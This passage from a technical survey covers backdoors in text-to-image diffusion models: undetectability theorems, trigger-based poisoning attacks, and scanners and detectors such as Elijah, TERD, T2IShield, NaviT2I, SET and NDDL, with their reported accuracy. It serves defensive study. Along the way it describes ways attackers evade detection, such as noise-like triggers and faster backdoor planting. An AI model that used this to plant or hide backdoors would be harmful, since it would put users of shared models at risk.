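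| Pichler and colleagues | weights and clean data | any model trained on data | yes, for poisoned training data |

The signature argument is the most general. Goldwasser and colleagues state it for outputs between −1 and 1, but it also works for images. The backdoored model gives the same image as the original unless the input contains a valid signature, so finding an input where the two differ requires forging a signature. This applies most directly to a model behind an API, because the provider can run any software and the customer can't read it. Such a service could match a benign model on every input that an efficient tester could find and still have a backdoor.

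The signature would be hard to hide in a prompt. An image classifier takes thousands of pixel values, and changing many of them slightly can leave the picture looking the same, but a prompt has much less room. Each dictionary entry carries at most about 15.6 bits, so a signature of 512 bits, a common length, would occupy at least 33 of the 75 places and look like gibberish. Kalavasis and colleagues face a similar problem with language models and assume a steganographic function, a way of hiding a message in ordinary-looking text, but a short prompt can't hide much. The starting noise has more space, but the attacker would need to control it, and a defender can prevent that by generating the noise independently.

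The white-box results are harder to transfer. The theorem about random Fourier features doesn't apply to a denoiser, which has many trained layers. Bogdanov and colleagues require a network that starts with a fixed random compressing layer, and neither Stable Diffusion's text encoder nor its denoiser does. Choudhary and colleagues' Sparse PCA step could apply to any large weight matrix, but their reference model counts as clean because noise in the weights doesn't change a classifier's labels, and such noise does change a text-to-image model's images. Someone would also have to prove that the hidden signal survives many layers of cross-attention and repeated denoising steps.

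It is unclear whether anyone has proved that a diffusion model can have an undetectable backdoor. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) claims "inherent undetectability" for an attack on a diffusion system's random number generator. Its reason is that existing defences examine parts of the system that the attack leaves unchanged, which wouldn't rule out a new defence.

The theorems show that a backdoor can be hidden in some networks even from a defender who has the complete weights, and nobody has shown that text-to-image models are an exception. The theorems do not prove that white-box inspection must fail.

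### Do real attackers reach this standard?

A defender might reply, with some support, that actual backdoors are much cruder than these. Goldwasser and colleagues think that attacks based on poisoned data are probably detectable, because earlier researchers found that such attacks leave statistical traces inside a network. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection has worked in specific settings. Attacks on text-to-image models mostly use short, fixed triggers, such as "cool car" or a Cyrillic letter, which a search could in principle find.

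But a detector's past success is weak evidence that it will catch an attacker who knows how it works. Choudhary and colleagues describe a cycle in which each new defence exploits some trace left by current attacks, and attackers then find ways to suppress that trace. A detector may catch every published backdoor only because the designers of those backdoors didn't know about it.

The theorems also assume an attacker who knows some cryptography. This requirement probably doesn't offer much protection, because once one person has written the software, others can reuse it. Choudhary and colleagues have already published their code, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the signature construction is simple enough to use in practice. A better explanation for the lack of such backdoors in text-to-image research may be that attackers don't need them, since a crude backdoor is enough if the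 main sharing sites don't check for backdoors.

A stronger reply is that some backdoors measurably worsen clean behaviour. The signature backdoor does not, but the attack by Choudhary and colleagues lowers accuracy on clean images. They report a loss of 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, although their detailed results range from 0.2 to 9.1. The noisy reference models stay within 0.2 points of the originals, so the noise didn't cause the larger losses.

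Someone who knows the original's accuracy can use this loss to detect the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the clean reference version of the ResNet-18 network averaged 86.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The backdoored version averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If both sets of results are roughly normally distributed, a cut-off at 85.5% would flag about 95% of the backdoored models and fewer than 2% of the clean ones. That is a distinguishing advantage of over 0.9, compared with 0.12 from three specialised detectors.

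This doesn't formally contradict the theorem, which concerns ever wider networks and allows a detector to succeed at any particular size. But measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so the guarantee doesn't yet hold for that network at the settings they used. Measuring accuracy would do little against their vision transformer, a more modern type of network, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%. The test also requires knowing what the accuracy should be, so a user who downloads a classifier advertised as 78% accurate and measures 78% has no reason to suspect a backdoor.

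For text-to-image models, the equivalent would be a difference in clean images that harmless fine-tuning couldn't explain. Comparing images that the suspect model and the original generate from the same seeds might reveal such a difference, so the test is useful for catching careless attacks.

A match also reduces the risk to ordinary users. If a model agrees with a benign one on nearly all the prompts they write, they will seldom activate a backdoor by accident, and practically never if it has a signature trigger. The remaining danger comes from people who know the trigger and use it deliberately.

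## Can a whole model be scanned before use?

Tests on clean prompts never include the trigger, so a scanner has to look for the trigger itself or for traces left in the weights when it was planted. Most scanners use trigger inversion, which starts with a meaningless input pattern and gradually adjusts it until it acts as a trigger would. This requires white-box access but not a benign model to compare against.

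The method comes from image classifiers. For each label, the scanner searches for a pattern that makes the classifier give that label to any picture. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, or the pattern changes the label of more than, say, 90% of test pictures, the classifier probably has a backdoor. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) points out that a diffusion model has no labels and that the defender doesn't know which picture the attacker chose. The search therefore needs a different goal. Researchers have found workable goals for triggers in the starting noise, but finding one for triggers in prompts is much harder.

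### Elijah's search through the noise

An and colleagues built Elijah, the first scanner for backdoored diffusion models. Suppose the trigger is a white square in one corner of the starting noise and the target is a picture of a pink hat. Ordinary starting noise averages zero everywhere. Adding the trigger $r$ moves the average to $r$, which An and colleagues call a distribution shift. To make the model produce the hat, the attacker trains the denoiser to pass on a scaled copy of this shift at every step, which a clean model is not trained to do.

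Elijah searches for a pattern $\tau$ that the denoiser passes on in this way. It checks only the first denoising step, because the input there is plain random noise. For later steps, the scanner would have to generate the half-finished images first. The search minimises

$$L(\tau)=\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,T)]-\lambda\tau\,\big\|,$$

where $\epsilon_\theta(\cdot,T)$ is the denoiser's noise prediction at that first step and $\lambda$ is the fraction of the pattern that should survive it. There is no text embedding in the formula because these models take no prompt. An and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which gave the best detection on a subset of their models.

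The scan has five steps:

1. Fill $\tau$ with random numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Add $\tau$ to a batch of new noise arrays, run the denoiser once on each, and average its predictions.
3. Adjust $\tau$ to reduce $L$, then repeat from step 2. An and colleagues used 10 or 100 rounds, depending on the type of model.
4. Add the final $\tau$ to new noise and generate 16 images.
5. Measure how similar the 16 images are and how noisy they look.

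A low value of $L$ does not by itself show that a model is backdoored. The denoiser's predictions on plain noise average roughly zero, so a pattern of zeros almost satisfies the condition in any model. The images are the better evidence. All 16 should show the hat if the model is backdoored, whereas a clean model usually produces poor, noisy images because the recovered pattern is unfamiliar input to the denoiser.

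An and colleagues measure similarity with what they call the uniformity score, the average distance between pairs of images:

$$U=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\|x_i-x_j\|.$$

A low score means the images are alike, despite the name. A defender who has clean models and some models backdoored by other attacks can train a small classifier on the two measurements. One who has only clean models sets a threshold that 5% of them fall below, and flags any suspect model that scores lower.

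The test covered 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, three noise-trigger attacks (BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion) and 13 samplers. The trained classifier was 100% accurate in five of the seven combinations of attack and model type, and 98.4% accurate in the other two. With thresholds set using only clean models, accuracy was 92.0% to 100% for the uniformity score and 96.4% to 100% for the noise measure.

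These accuracies mostly reflect how well the scanners catch backdoors, and less how well they avoid false alarms. Each test included all the models from one attack but only a fifth of the clean ones. Counting each model once, the tests covered about 30 clean models and 296 backdoored ones, so a scanner that flagged everything would be right about 91% of the time. The perfect scores can't have come from flagging everything, but they include few clean models. By the $3/n$ rule, even with no false alarms among 30 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be about 10%.

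Elijah still detected backdoors when An and colleagues varied the trigger size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 pixels and the share of poisoned data from 5% to 90%. The pattern it recovered usually differed from the attacker's, but this doesn't matter for detection because several patterns can activate the same backdoor. In one experiment, a quick repair disabled the original trigger, and the search then found another pattern that still produced the target.

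Elijah's designers also tried to evade it. In one attempt they trained the model to suppress the shift that Elijah detects, and in another they introduced the shift one step later. Both times the backdoor stopped working. This is encouraging, but two attempts by the scanner's designers don't cover everything a determined attacker might try. Other researchers have since built imperceptible noise triggers that evade Elijah.

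### Other scanners for noise triggers

*TERD* (2024) starts from a general description of how attackers prepare poisoned training data. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *BadBlocks*, summarise it as

$$x_t=a(x_0,t)\,x_0+b(t)\,\epsilon+c(t)\,r.$$

At step $t$, the training example is a mixture of an image $x_0$, random noise $\epsilon$ and the trigger $r$. Attacks differ in how much of each they use, so one formula can describe several attacks. TERD searches for an $r$ that fits the suspect model.

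TERD judges a model by how far noise containing the recovered trigger is from ordinary noise, not by whether the model's pictures look alike. It measures this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If the trigger $r$ only shifts the mean of standard noise, the divergence equals $\|r\|^2/2$, which is zero for an empty trigger and grows with the trigger's strength.

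*TERD* reports flagging every backdoored model or input and clearing every benign one, across various trigger sizes and poisoning rates. Giving the two rates separately avoids the problem with Elijah's overall accuracy. But the method relies on the trigger making the noise look unusual, which an attacker can try to avoid. *DisDet* (Sui, 2025) describes a check on incoming noise that caught 100% of the triggers from existing attacks, but a trigger trained to resemble ordinary noise passed it nearly every time. That check examines inputs, not models, but a trigger that barely changes the noise should also be harder for TERD to recognise.

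*Diff-Cleanse* (2024) searches for a noise pattern that makes the model's images less varied. It measures this with the Max Similarity Cluster Ratio, which, as its name suggests, reflects how many of the images fall into one group of near-duplicates. The method needs fewer assumptions than Elijah about how the denoiser passes on a shift, but a stronger one about the target. If a noise trigger produced many different pictures of dogs, there might be no large group of near-duplicates. The usual tests use a single fixed picture as the target, which suits this method well. *Diff-Cleanse* reports nearly 100% detection accuracy on hundreds of models, across three attacks and many settings.

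Truong and Le (2025) report in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* that Elijah and TERD work well only in standard cases. Both had low accuracy when the attacker poisoned little of the training data or used a complex trigger. This conflicts with An and colleagues' results, in which Elijah detected every backdoor down to a poisoning rate of 5%. The triggers may explain the difference, since An and colleagues' examples include simple shapes such as a white square and a stop sign.

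Truong and Le's scanner, PureDiffusion, examines several denoising steps instead of only the first. They observed that a backdoored model removes the trigger from the noise gradually, so each step carries some evidence of what the trigger looked like. Using several steps may therefore make the trigger easier to recover. Truong and Le report near-perfect detection accuracy, but they also present the framework as a way to strengthen attacks.

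All four scanners look for a fixed pattern added to the starting noise. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, 2026) reports that even a noise-based backdoor may not need such a pattern. Users can block noise triggers by generating their own starting noise, so a trigger in the prompt is the greater danger for most users.

### Why prompts are harder to search

VillanDiffusion can put its trigger in the prompt as well as in the noise, but An and colleagues tested Elijah only against the noise version. High accuracy in that test therefore doesn't show that Elijah can detect VillanDiffusion's text triggers. Wu and colleagues note that Elijah and TERD mainly address noise triggers, and that defences for add-on components have been little studied.

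One obstacle is that words are discrete. A search through the noise can make one spot slightly brighter, check whether the result improved and continue in that direction. A search through words can't move slightly from "warm" toward "cool" in the same way, because it can only replace one word with another. The alternative is to try every entry in the model's dictionary. Stable Diffusion's has about 49,000, and generating one image for each would take about 27 hours at two seconds per image. Testing every pair, which would be necessary to find a trigger such as "beautiful cat", would take about 150 years.

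The search must also cover different placements, because an attacker may insert a trigger, append it or substitute it for part of the prompt. A ten-word prompt has 11 places to insert a dictionary entry and 10 words to replace, so trying every entry in every position gives about a million variants of that one prompt. Most of them would miss a trigger like "cool car", which only works if the prompt also mentions a car.

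A scanner could avoid the problem of words being discrete by searching for a word vector directly, without requiring it to match any real word. Gradients would then work as they do for noise. But this search would probably find a "trigger" in every clean model. Textual inversion, the new-word method of personalisation, finds such vectors in benign models, so finding one isn't evidence of a backdoor. The scanner could replace the vector with the nearest real word, but the effect might then disappear.

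A more basic problem is that words are supposed to control the picture. A noise pattern that always produces the same hat is suspicious because noise patterns have no legitimate meaning. But in any model that works properly, adding "cat" to a prompt makes a cat appear, and adding "on a plain white background" makes images more alike. A text scanner therefore has to find words whose effect contradicts their meaning, which requires some way to decide what the picture should show. If it uses a second model to compare the picture with the prompt, it will inherit that model's mistakes.

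The target may also be too small for a similarity test to detect. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* that a text trigger may change only a patch or one object. Suppose a backdoor covers one-sixteenth of every image with the same patch, and the images otherwise vary evenly across their area. Elijah's uniformity score would fall by only about 3%, compared with 100% if the backdoor produced the same image every time. If the backdoor turns dogs into cats, the score might not fall at all, since cats can vary as much as dogs.

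These difficulties have led some researchers to stop looking for the trigger. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) describes triggers as diverse, covert and hard to recover accurately, so it instead checks whether the denoiser's predictions change abruptly between steps. However, this method tests one prompt at a time, so it doesn't scan a whole model before use.

### STEDiff and traces in the weights

If planting a backdoor leaves a recognisable trace in the weights, a scanner may not need the trigger. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STEDiff*, report two such traces. The first, which they call enrichment, is an abnormal accumulation of gradients. A gradient is the correction that a training step makes to the weights, and under the simplest training rule the total change is the sum of these corrections:

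$$\hat\theta-\theta=-\eta\sum_k g_k.$$

Here $\theta$ and $\hat\theta$ are the weights before and after training, $g_k$ is the gradient at step $k$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Corrections add up when they point the same way and partly cancel when they point in different directions. An attacker repeatedly trains the model on the same link between trigger and target, so the corrections plausibly build up in particular weights.

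The second trace is in the timing, since Pan and colleagues found that only a limited set of denoising steps is critical to planting a backdoor. Their detector, STEDF, combines this uneven pattern across time steps with the enrichment in the weights, and they report a detection rate of "up to 99.8%". They also used the two findings to plant backdoors up to 15 times faster, with 82% less graphics memory.

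It is unclear whether the 99.8% refers to models or prompts. Li, Liu and colleagues describe STEDF as a way to tell malicious models from benign ones, but in their comparison they scored it on benign and triggered prompts. If a detector catches 998 of 1,000 triggered prompts on one backdoored model, it works well against that backdoor, but it has been tested on only one backdoored model. Someone deciding whether to download a model needs to know how many backdoored models the detector catches and how many benign ones it flags. A detection rate doesn't measure false alarms, and "up to" suggests that 99.8% was the best result, not the average.

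A defender who has the original weights can easily calculate the total change in STEDF's formula by subtracting them from the final weights. Without the original weights, the detector would have to recognise enrichment from the final weights alone, which seems harder.

Benign fine-tuning also accumulates gradients, so the critical test for STEDF is whether it can distinguish backdoored models from benign personalised ones, not only from untouched base models.

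### Text encoders and add-on files

Scanning the text encoder separately doesn't require generating images, so an exhaustive search takes much less compute. In the Rickrolling attack described earlier, any prompt containing the trigger gets nearly the same embedding as a hidden description. A defender could add each dictionary entry to 20 unrelated prompts and check whether the 20 embeddings become almost identical. The scan would need about a million embeddings, which would take less than 20 minutes at 1,000 per second.

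This should catch a single-entry trigger that overrides the whole prompt. It would miss many triggers made of several words, and it might miss a backdoor that changes only the style, because the 20 embeddings could still differ considerably from one another. It also can't detect BadT2I or EvilEdit, which leave the encoder unchanged. It is unclear whether anyone has tested such a scanner on text-to-image models.

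*When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) reports that poisoning an encoder also distorts the meaning of prompts without the trigger. It traces this distortion to the encoder's Jacobian, a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Near the attacker's target, the poisoned encoder becomes unusually sensitive, and the distortion spreads to related concepts. A scanner could look for such sensitive regions without the trigger, but it would need a baseline for normal sensitivity, because legitimate training also changes an encoder.

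A defender can find the new-word version of Huang and colleagues' personalisation attack by comparing the model's dictionary with the published original, listing any extra entries and generating a few pictures from each. Benign personalisation also adds entries, so an extra entry isn't suspicious in itself, but its pictures should match what the file's creator advertised.

A LoRA file gives a scanner several advantages. It contains the whole change to the model and nothing else, written as the product of two narrow matrices, $\Delta W=BA$. With a typical width of 8, the file stores the change to a 1,280 by 1,280 weight matrix in about 20,000 numbers instead of 1.6 million. The defender usually also has the base model, so they can generate images with and without the file.

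The advertised purpose also narrows the search. For a file that claims to improve cars, a defender could try 10,000 common adjectives before "car", one at a time, and check whether each image shows a car. At two seconds per image, this would take under six hours. The search would find MasqLoRA's "cool car", but not a trigger that needs two adjectives or a particular sentence.

A scanner based only on the weights would need examples of normal LoRAs for comparison. It could score a collection of clean files and set its threshold from the results, as in Elijah's second decision rule. Sharing sites have plenty of LoRAs, but a defender would first have to find some known to be clean. As with encoders, it is unclear whether anyone has published a tested scanner for backdoored text-to-image LoRAs.

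### What "no backdoor found" means

The meaning of a negative result depends on what the scanner searched for.

| Scanner | What a negative result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Elijah | The search found no noise pattern that makes the images nearly identical | Prompt triggers, and noise triggers with varied targets |
| TERD | The search recovered no trigger that makes the noise look unusual | Prompt triggers, and triggers that resemble ordinary noise |
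| Diff-Cleanse | The search found no noise pattern that greatly reduces variety | Prompt triggers, and noise triggers with varied targets |
| PureDiffusion | The search found no trigger-like shift across several denoising steps | Prompt triggers, and backdoors that need no pattern in the starting noise |
| STEDF | The weights and timing do not resemble those of the backdoors used to develop it | Attacks that leave different traces, and possibly any prompt nobody has tested |

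A search can miss a trigger even within its own category, because its adjustments may lead to a poor pattern that no small change improves. Repeating the search from different starting patterns makes this less likely, but none of these scanners bounds the remaining risk, unlike Xiang and colleagues' detector, which does so for certain classifiers. No efficient search would succeed against a backdoor whose trigger is a signature.

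Suppose 1% of the models on a sharing site have backdoors, and three-quarters of those backdoors use text triggers while the rest use noise triggers. If a scanner catches every noise trigger, misses every text trigger and flags 5% of clean models, a model that passes would still have about a 0.8% chance of having a backdoor, down from 1% before the scan. About 5% of the models it flags would have a backdoor.

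A defender can check those alarms, though, if the scanner recovers a working trigger. If adding the trigger to new noise produces the same pink hat every time, that is strong evidence, and anyone with the model can reproduce it. A high score based on the weights alone doesn't give the defender a comparable test to run.

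## How do detectors that read the model's internals flag a triggered prompt?

Prompt-level detectors can catch a trigger when someone uses it, so the defender doesn't have to find it in advance. They check each incoming prompt while the model is processing it and flag the prompt if the model reacts to it in an unusual way.

The five detectors described here need white-box access. Each computes one score per prompt from the model's internals and blocks the prompt if the score crosses a threshold. The earlier detectors look for a specific anomaly that known triggers cause, while the later ones learn how the model normally behaves and flag departures from it.

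### T2IShield and attention maps that look alike

When a model draws a boat on a lake, the cross-attention maps of "boat" and "lake" normally highlight different parts of the picture. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *T2IShield* that a trigger can make the maps of all the words look alike, as in a prompt containing "latte", a trigger planted with VillanDiffusion. They call this the "Assimilation Phenomenon" and suggest that a trigger has to suppress the other words to produce its target.

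T2IShield has two tests for it. Both start by averaging each word's map over 50 denoising steps. The simpler one then measures how far the maps are from their common average $\bar M$:

$$F=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big\|M^{(i)}-\bar M\big\|_F.$$

Here $M^{(i)}$ is the map of word or word fragment $i$, $L$ is the number of maps, and the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If all the maps were identical, $F$ would be zero. The test flags a prompt when $F$ is below 2.5.

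The covariance test keeps more detail. It compresses each map to 20 numbers and calculates how those numbers vary together from word to word, which gives a covariance matrix for the prompt. It then takes the logarithm of this matrix and applies linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding the direction that best separates two labelled groups.

Wang and colleagues fitted both tests on labelled examples, 3,000 benign prompts from DiffusionDB and 3,000 triggered ones. They then evaluated the tests on the same number of new prompts, with new triggers and targets but the same two attacks, Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion. The average F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 86.5% for the Frobenius test and 88.9% for the covariance test. The covariance test scored higher on VillanDiffusion, at about 87% against 78% for the Frobenius test, but lower on Rickrolling,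 at 91% against 95%.

The best threshold depends on the attack, and a defender doesn't know which attack was used. When Wang and colleagues set the Frobenius threshold using Rickrolling alone, the test detected 71.0% of VillanDiffusion's triggered prompts. Setting it using VillanDiffusion raised the share detected to 98.2% but lowered precision from 86.4% to 63.3%.

The right threshold may also depend on the model. With the same threshold of 2.5, precision was 92.5% on Rickrolling and 66.1% on VillanDiffusion. If both tests used an even mix of benign and triggered prompts, the detector flagged about 8% of benign prompts on Rickrolling and about half on VillanDiffusion, possibly because Rickrolling leaves the denoiser unchanged, while VillanDiffusion adds a LoRA trained on pictures of faces, which could alter the attention maps of benign prompts too.

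The two tests take about 10 milliseconds each, but they need maps from all 50 steps, so the model has to finish denoising first. For flagged prompts, T2IShield also tries to find the trigger. It splits the prompt in half, generates a picture from each half, and keeps a half whose picture closely resembles the original. It repeats this until one word is left, or dismisses the prompt as a false alarm if neither half reproduces the picture. This search had an F1 score of 86.4% and took about 39 seconds per prompt. It works only if a single word is enough to produce the target, so it would probably fail on a two-word trigger like "beautiful cat" if the split fell between the words.

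### Attention that changes too slowly

Averaging the maps over 50 steps discards information about how they change. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the change from one step to the next. It focuses on the end-of-text token, a marker that follows the last word and whose vector summarises the whole prompt.

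In a benign run, attention gradually moves from this marker to the important words, so the marker's map changes faster than the average map. In a triggered run, the marker's map tends to change more slowly. Wang and colleagues suggest this happens because the backdoored model has learned to produce a specific pattern, which slows the spread of attention to the other words.

The simpler version of their detector, DAA-I, calculates the difference in speed at each step:

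$$\big\|M_{\text{end}}^{t+1}-M_{\text{end}}^{t}\big\|_F-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i\ne\text{end}}\big\|M_i^{t+1}-M_i^{t}\big\|_F.$$

It adds up these differences over a few early steps and flags the prompt if the total is at most 0.00048. That threshold is just above zero, so in effect it flags a prompt when the marker's map does not change faster than the others.

The second version, DAA-S, also takes account of how similar the maps are to one another. It gives each map a state $x_i$, collects the states in a vector $X$, and lets them evolve according to

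$$\frac{dX}{dt}=FX+cAX.$$

The matrix $A$ pulls the states of similar maps together, and $c$ sets the strength of this pull. $F$ makes every state decay towards zero, ten times as strongly for the end marker as for the words. As before, the detector then compares how fast the marker's state changes with the average speed of the others.

Wang and colleagues trained six backdoors for each of five attacks. They chose the thresholds and time steps using benign and triggered prompts from four of the six, and tested the detector on the other two. The benign prompts were copies of the triggered ones with the trigger removed, so the detector couldn't succeed just by recognising a difference in subject. They left out triggered prompts that failed to produce the target. DAA-I had an average F1 score of 74.6% and an AUROC of 86.2%, while DAA-S reached 79.5% and 87.7%.

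The averages don't show that DAA-S fails in two different ways. On the sentence-structure attack, it had an AUROC of 97.5% but an F1 score of only 66.7%, the same F1 score as flagging every prompt in an even mix of triggered and benign prompts. Its score separates the two kinds of prompt very well, but the threshold, shared by all five attacks, is wrong for this one. On BadT2I, the AUROC was 61.3%, so the score separates them poorly and changing the threshold wouldn't help much.

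Both versions need only the first five or six denoising steps, so a defender can stop a triggered prompt before the model produces an image. A check took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, compared with about 3.2 seconds for T2IShield on the same graphics card. Wang and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by modifying EvilEdit to leave the end marker out of its edit. The AUROC of DAA-S fell only from 86.0% to 82.8%, while the attack success rate fell from 80% to 56%. A different way of hiding the trigger might have reduced the attack success rate less.

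### NaviT2I and the effect of masking one word

A trigger can turn a dog into a cat without suppressing the rest of the prompt. Zhai and colleagues argue that earlier detectors fail on such backdoors because they rely on the trigger dominating everything else. Their detector, NaviT2I, examines each word's effect separately.

They first took four backdoored models and masked one word of a prompt at a time. They recorded how much this changed the share of the model's neurons with outputs above a set level. Averaged over 500 prompts, masking a trigger word changed this share far more than masking a word in a benign prompt. With Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, masking an ordinary word in a triggered prompt barely changed it, as expected if the trigger dominates. With BadT2I and EvilEdit, masking ordinary words still had an effect, and the trigger stood out less.

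The differences were largest in the first denoising steps. Zhai and colleagues support this with a theorem about how much the denoiser's prediction can depend on the prompt. For two prompts $c$ and $c'$,

$$\big\|\epsilon(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon(x_t,t,c')\big\|\le O\!\left(\frac1\alpha\,e^{-1/(2\sigma_t^2)}\right),$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the noise level at step $t$ and $\alpha$ is small if an image leaves almost no doubt about its prompt. The exponential is about 0.6 at a noise level of 1 and about 0.000004 at a level of 0.2, so the words should matter very little once most of the noise is gone. The proof assumes a perfectly trained model, and an upper bound can't show that the words do matter early on. But the researchers also switched prompts partway through a 50-step run, and the picture followed the earlier prompt even when the later one had more of the steps.

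NaviT2I therefore runs only the first step. It masks each word in turn, except very common ones such as "the", and measures how much each layer's activations change. It also adjusts each word's score for how much masking the word changes the prompt's meaning, according to *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). This adjustment presumably keeps a word such as "elephant" from looking suspicious merely because the picture depends on it. The detector then checks whether any word's score is an outlier compared with the rest of the prompt.

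The defender sets the threshold using only the scores of clean prompts, so no triggered examples are needed. Zhai and colleagues assume the defender has only a limited number of benign samples. In their tests, NaviT2I's average AUROC and accuracy were about 20% better than those of the best earlier detector, and a check took 7% to 14% of the time needed to generate a picture.

NaviT2I still looks for a particular anomaly, one word with an unusually strong effect. If the trigger is a whole sentence or a grammatical pattern, several words may share the effect so that none stands out.

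### SET and the response to scaled attention

The first three detectors compare the model's attention or activations as it processes a prompt, with or without a word masked. SET, the detector in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, changes the attention mechanism itself and measures how the model responds. It multiplies the cross-attention scores $S$, one for each region and word, by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax function turns them into weights:

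$$R^{\lambda}=\mathrm{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V.$$

Suppose a region gives 60% of its attention to "cat" and 40% to "garden". The split becomes about 52 to 48 with $\lambda=0.2$ and about 98 to 2 with $\lambda=10$. SET uses the factors 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20 and records the mean squared difference between each new response and the ordinary one.

Li and colleagues work out the two-word case to show why a backdoor might change this response. If the scores are $a$ and $b$, the weights are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the words contribute the values $v_1$ and $v_2$, then a small change in $\lambda$ changes the response at the rate

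$$\frac{dR^\lambda}{d\lambda}=p_1p_2(a-b)(v_1-v_2).$$

The response changes quickly only if the two words have different scores and different values, and neither already receives nearly all the attention. A backdoor can alter any of these.

Li and colleagues also prove that, near $\lambda=1$, the average squared difference grows as $\Gamma(\lambda-1)^2$. If the coefficient $\Gamma$ differs between benign and triggered prompts, the two groups respond differently on average. The theorem assumes this difference in $\Gamma$, so only experiments can show whether it exists for a real backdoor. The theorem also applies only to small changes, and a factor of 20 is large. They acknowledge both limits.

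The theorem leaves open which group responds more strongly, and this varies between attacks. SET therefore can't use a rule such as "flag the prompts that respond most". Instead, it learns the normal response from 1,000 clean prompts:

1. Run each clean prompt through the suspect model and record its responses to the five factors over the first five denoising steps, in selected attention layers.
2. Use a small neural network to turn these measurements into a point $z_i$.
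3. Average the points, leave out the few that are farthest away, and average again to get a fixed centre $c$.
4. Train the network to gather the clean points inside a sphere of radius $R$ around that centre.

The training in the last step minimises

$$R^2+\frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\!\big(0,\|z_i-c\|^2-R^2\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of clean prompts. The first term makes the sphere small, the second penalises clean points outside it, and $\nu$ sets roughly what share of them may stay outside. SET flags any new prompt whose point lies outside the sphere.

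Across five attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.4, SET had an average AUROC of 95.1% and an accuracy of 84.8%. On the sentence-structure attack, its AUROC was 92.9%, but its accuracy was only 64.9%, when guessing would give 50%. Distance from the centre still separated triggered prompts from clean ones well, but the radius learned from clean prompts was a poor threshold, a problem DAA-S also had with this attack.

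SET's sensitivity to its settings is a bigger concern. When the number of clean prompts was changed from 1,000, the average AUROC was 37.8% with 600 prompts, 61.8% with 800, 44.5% with 1,200 and 70.1% with 1,500. A value below 50% means triggered prompts tended to land closer to the clean centre than clean prompts did. Li and colleagues explain that too few prompts describe normal behaviour poorly, while too many make the normal region too wide, but that doesn't explain why 1,500 prompts worked better than 1,200.

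Each of the 18 alternatives tested changed one default setting, and none had an AUROC above 77.6%. The default may have worked so well partly because it suited these particular attacks. A defender would have trouble finding such settings for a new model, since comparing AUROCs requires triggered prompts.

### Predicting the next denoising step

Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning (NDDL), by Li and colleagues, also learns from benign prompts alone, but it leaves the attention mechanism unchanged. It trains a small neural network to predict how a benign run continues from one denoising step to the next. It flags a prompt as suspicious if the model's next step is far from the prediction.

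NDDL uses three signals at each step: the cross-attention weights, the latent array that will become the picture, and the denoiser's noise prediction. It summarises each signal with four kinds of measurement. For attention, these include how concentrated the weights are and how much the layer's parallel parts, called heads, differ from one another. For the other two signals, they include the overall size of the numbers, their change since the previous step, and the balance between coarse and fine detail. The rescaled measurements form a list of $d$ numbers, $r_t$.

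The predictor $G_\theta$ takes this list and the step number and estimates the change to the next list, so the prediction is $\hat r_{t+1}=r_t+G_\theta(r_t,t)$. NDDL divides part of the run into short windows $W_i$, averages the squared error over each window, and uses the largest average as the prompt's score:

$$E_t=\frac1d\big\|r_{t+1}-\hat r_{t+1}\big\|^2,\qquad S(p)=\max_i\frac{1}{|W_i|}\sum_{t\in W_i}E_t.$$

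For example, suppose the list has only one number, which starts at 10, and the predictor has learned from benign runs that this number falls by 1 at each step. Each prediction is then 1 less than the value just observed.

| Step | Benign prompt: predicted | Observed | Squared error | Triggered prompt: predicted | Observed | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 0.04 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 0.01 |
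| 2 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 0.04 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 0.01 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 0.01 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 1.00 |

With windows of two steps, the benign prompt's averages are 0.04 and 0.01, so its score is 0.04. The triggered prompt's averages are 0.025 and 2.5, so its score is 2.5. Taking the largest window average matters because the trigger disturbs only two steps. In a 50-step run where the other errors averaged 0.025, the triggered prompt's average over the whole run would be only about 0.12.

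To set the threshold, NDDL scores a separate set of benign prompts and fits a normal distribution to the results. It flags any prompt that scores above

$$\mu_{\text{benign}}+m\,\sigma_{\text{benign}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation and the defender chooses $m$. If 200 benign prompts averaged 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02, then $m=3$ would put the threshold at 0.11, and the detector would flag the triggered prompt easily. For scores that really followed a normal distribution, it would also flag about 0.13% of benign prompts. The real share is probably higher, because the largest of several averaged squared errors can be far above its usual value but never below zero.

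On Stable Diffusion v1.5, NDDL's accuracy ranged from 96.8% to 99.0% across five attacks, and its AUROC from 97.0% to 99.2%. Li and colleagues then removed signals one at a time and repeated the test on BadT2I.

| Signals used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
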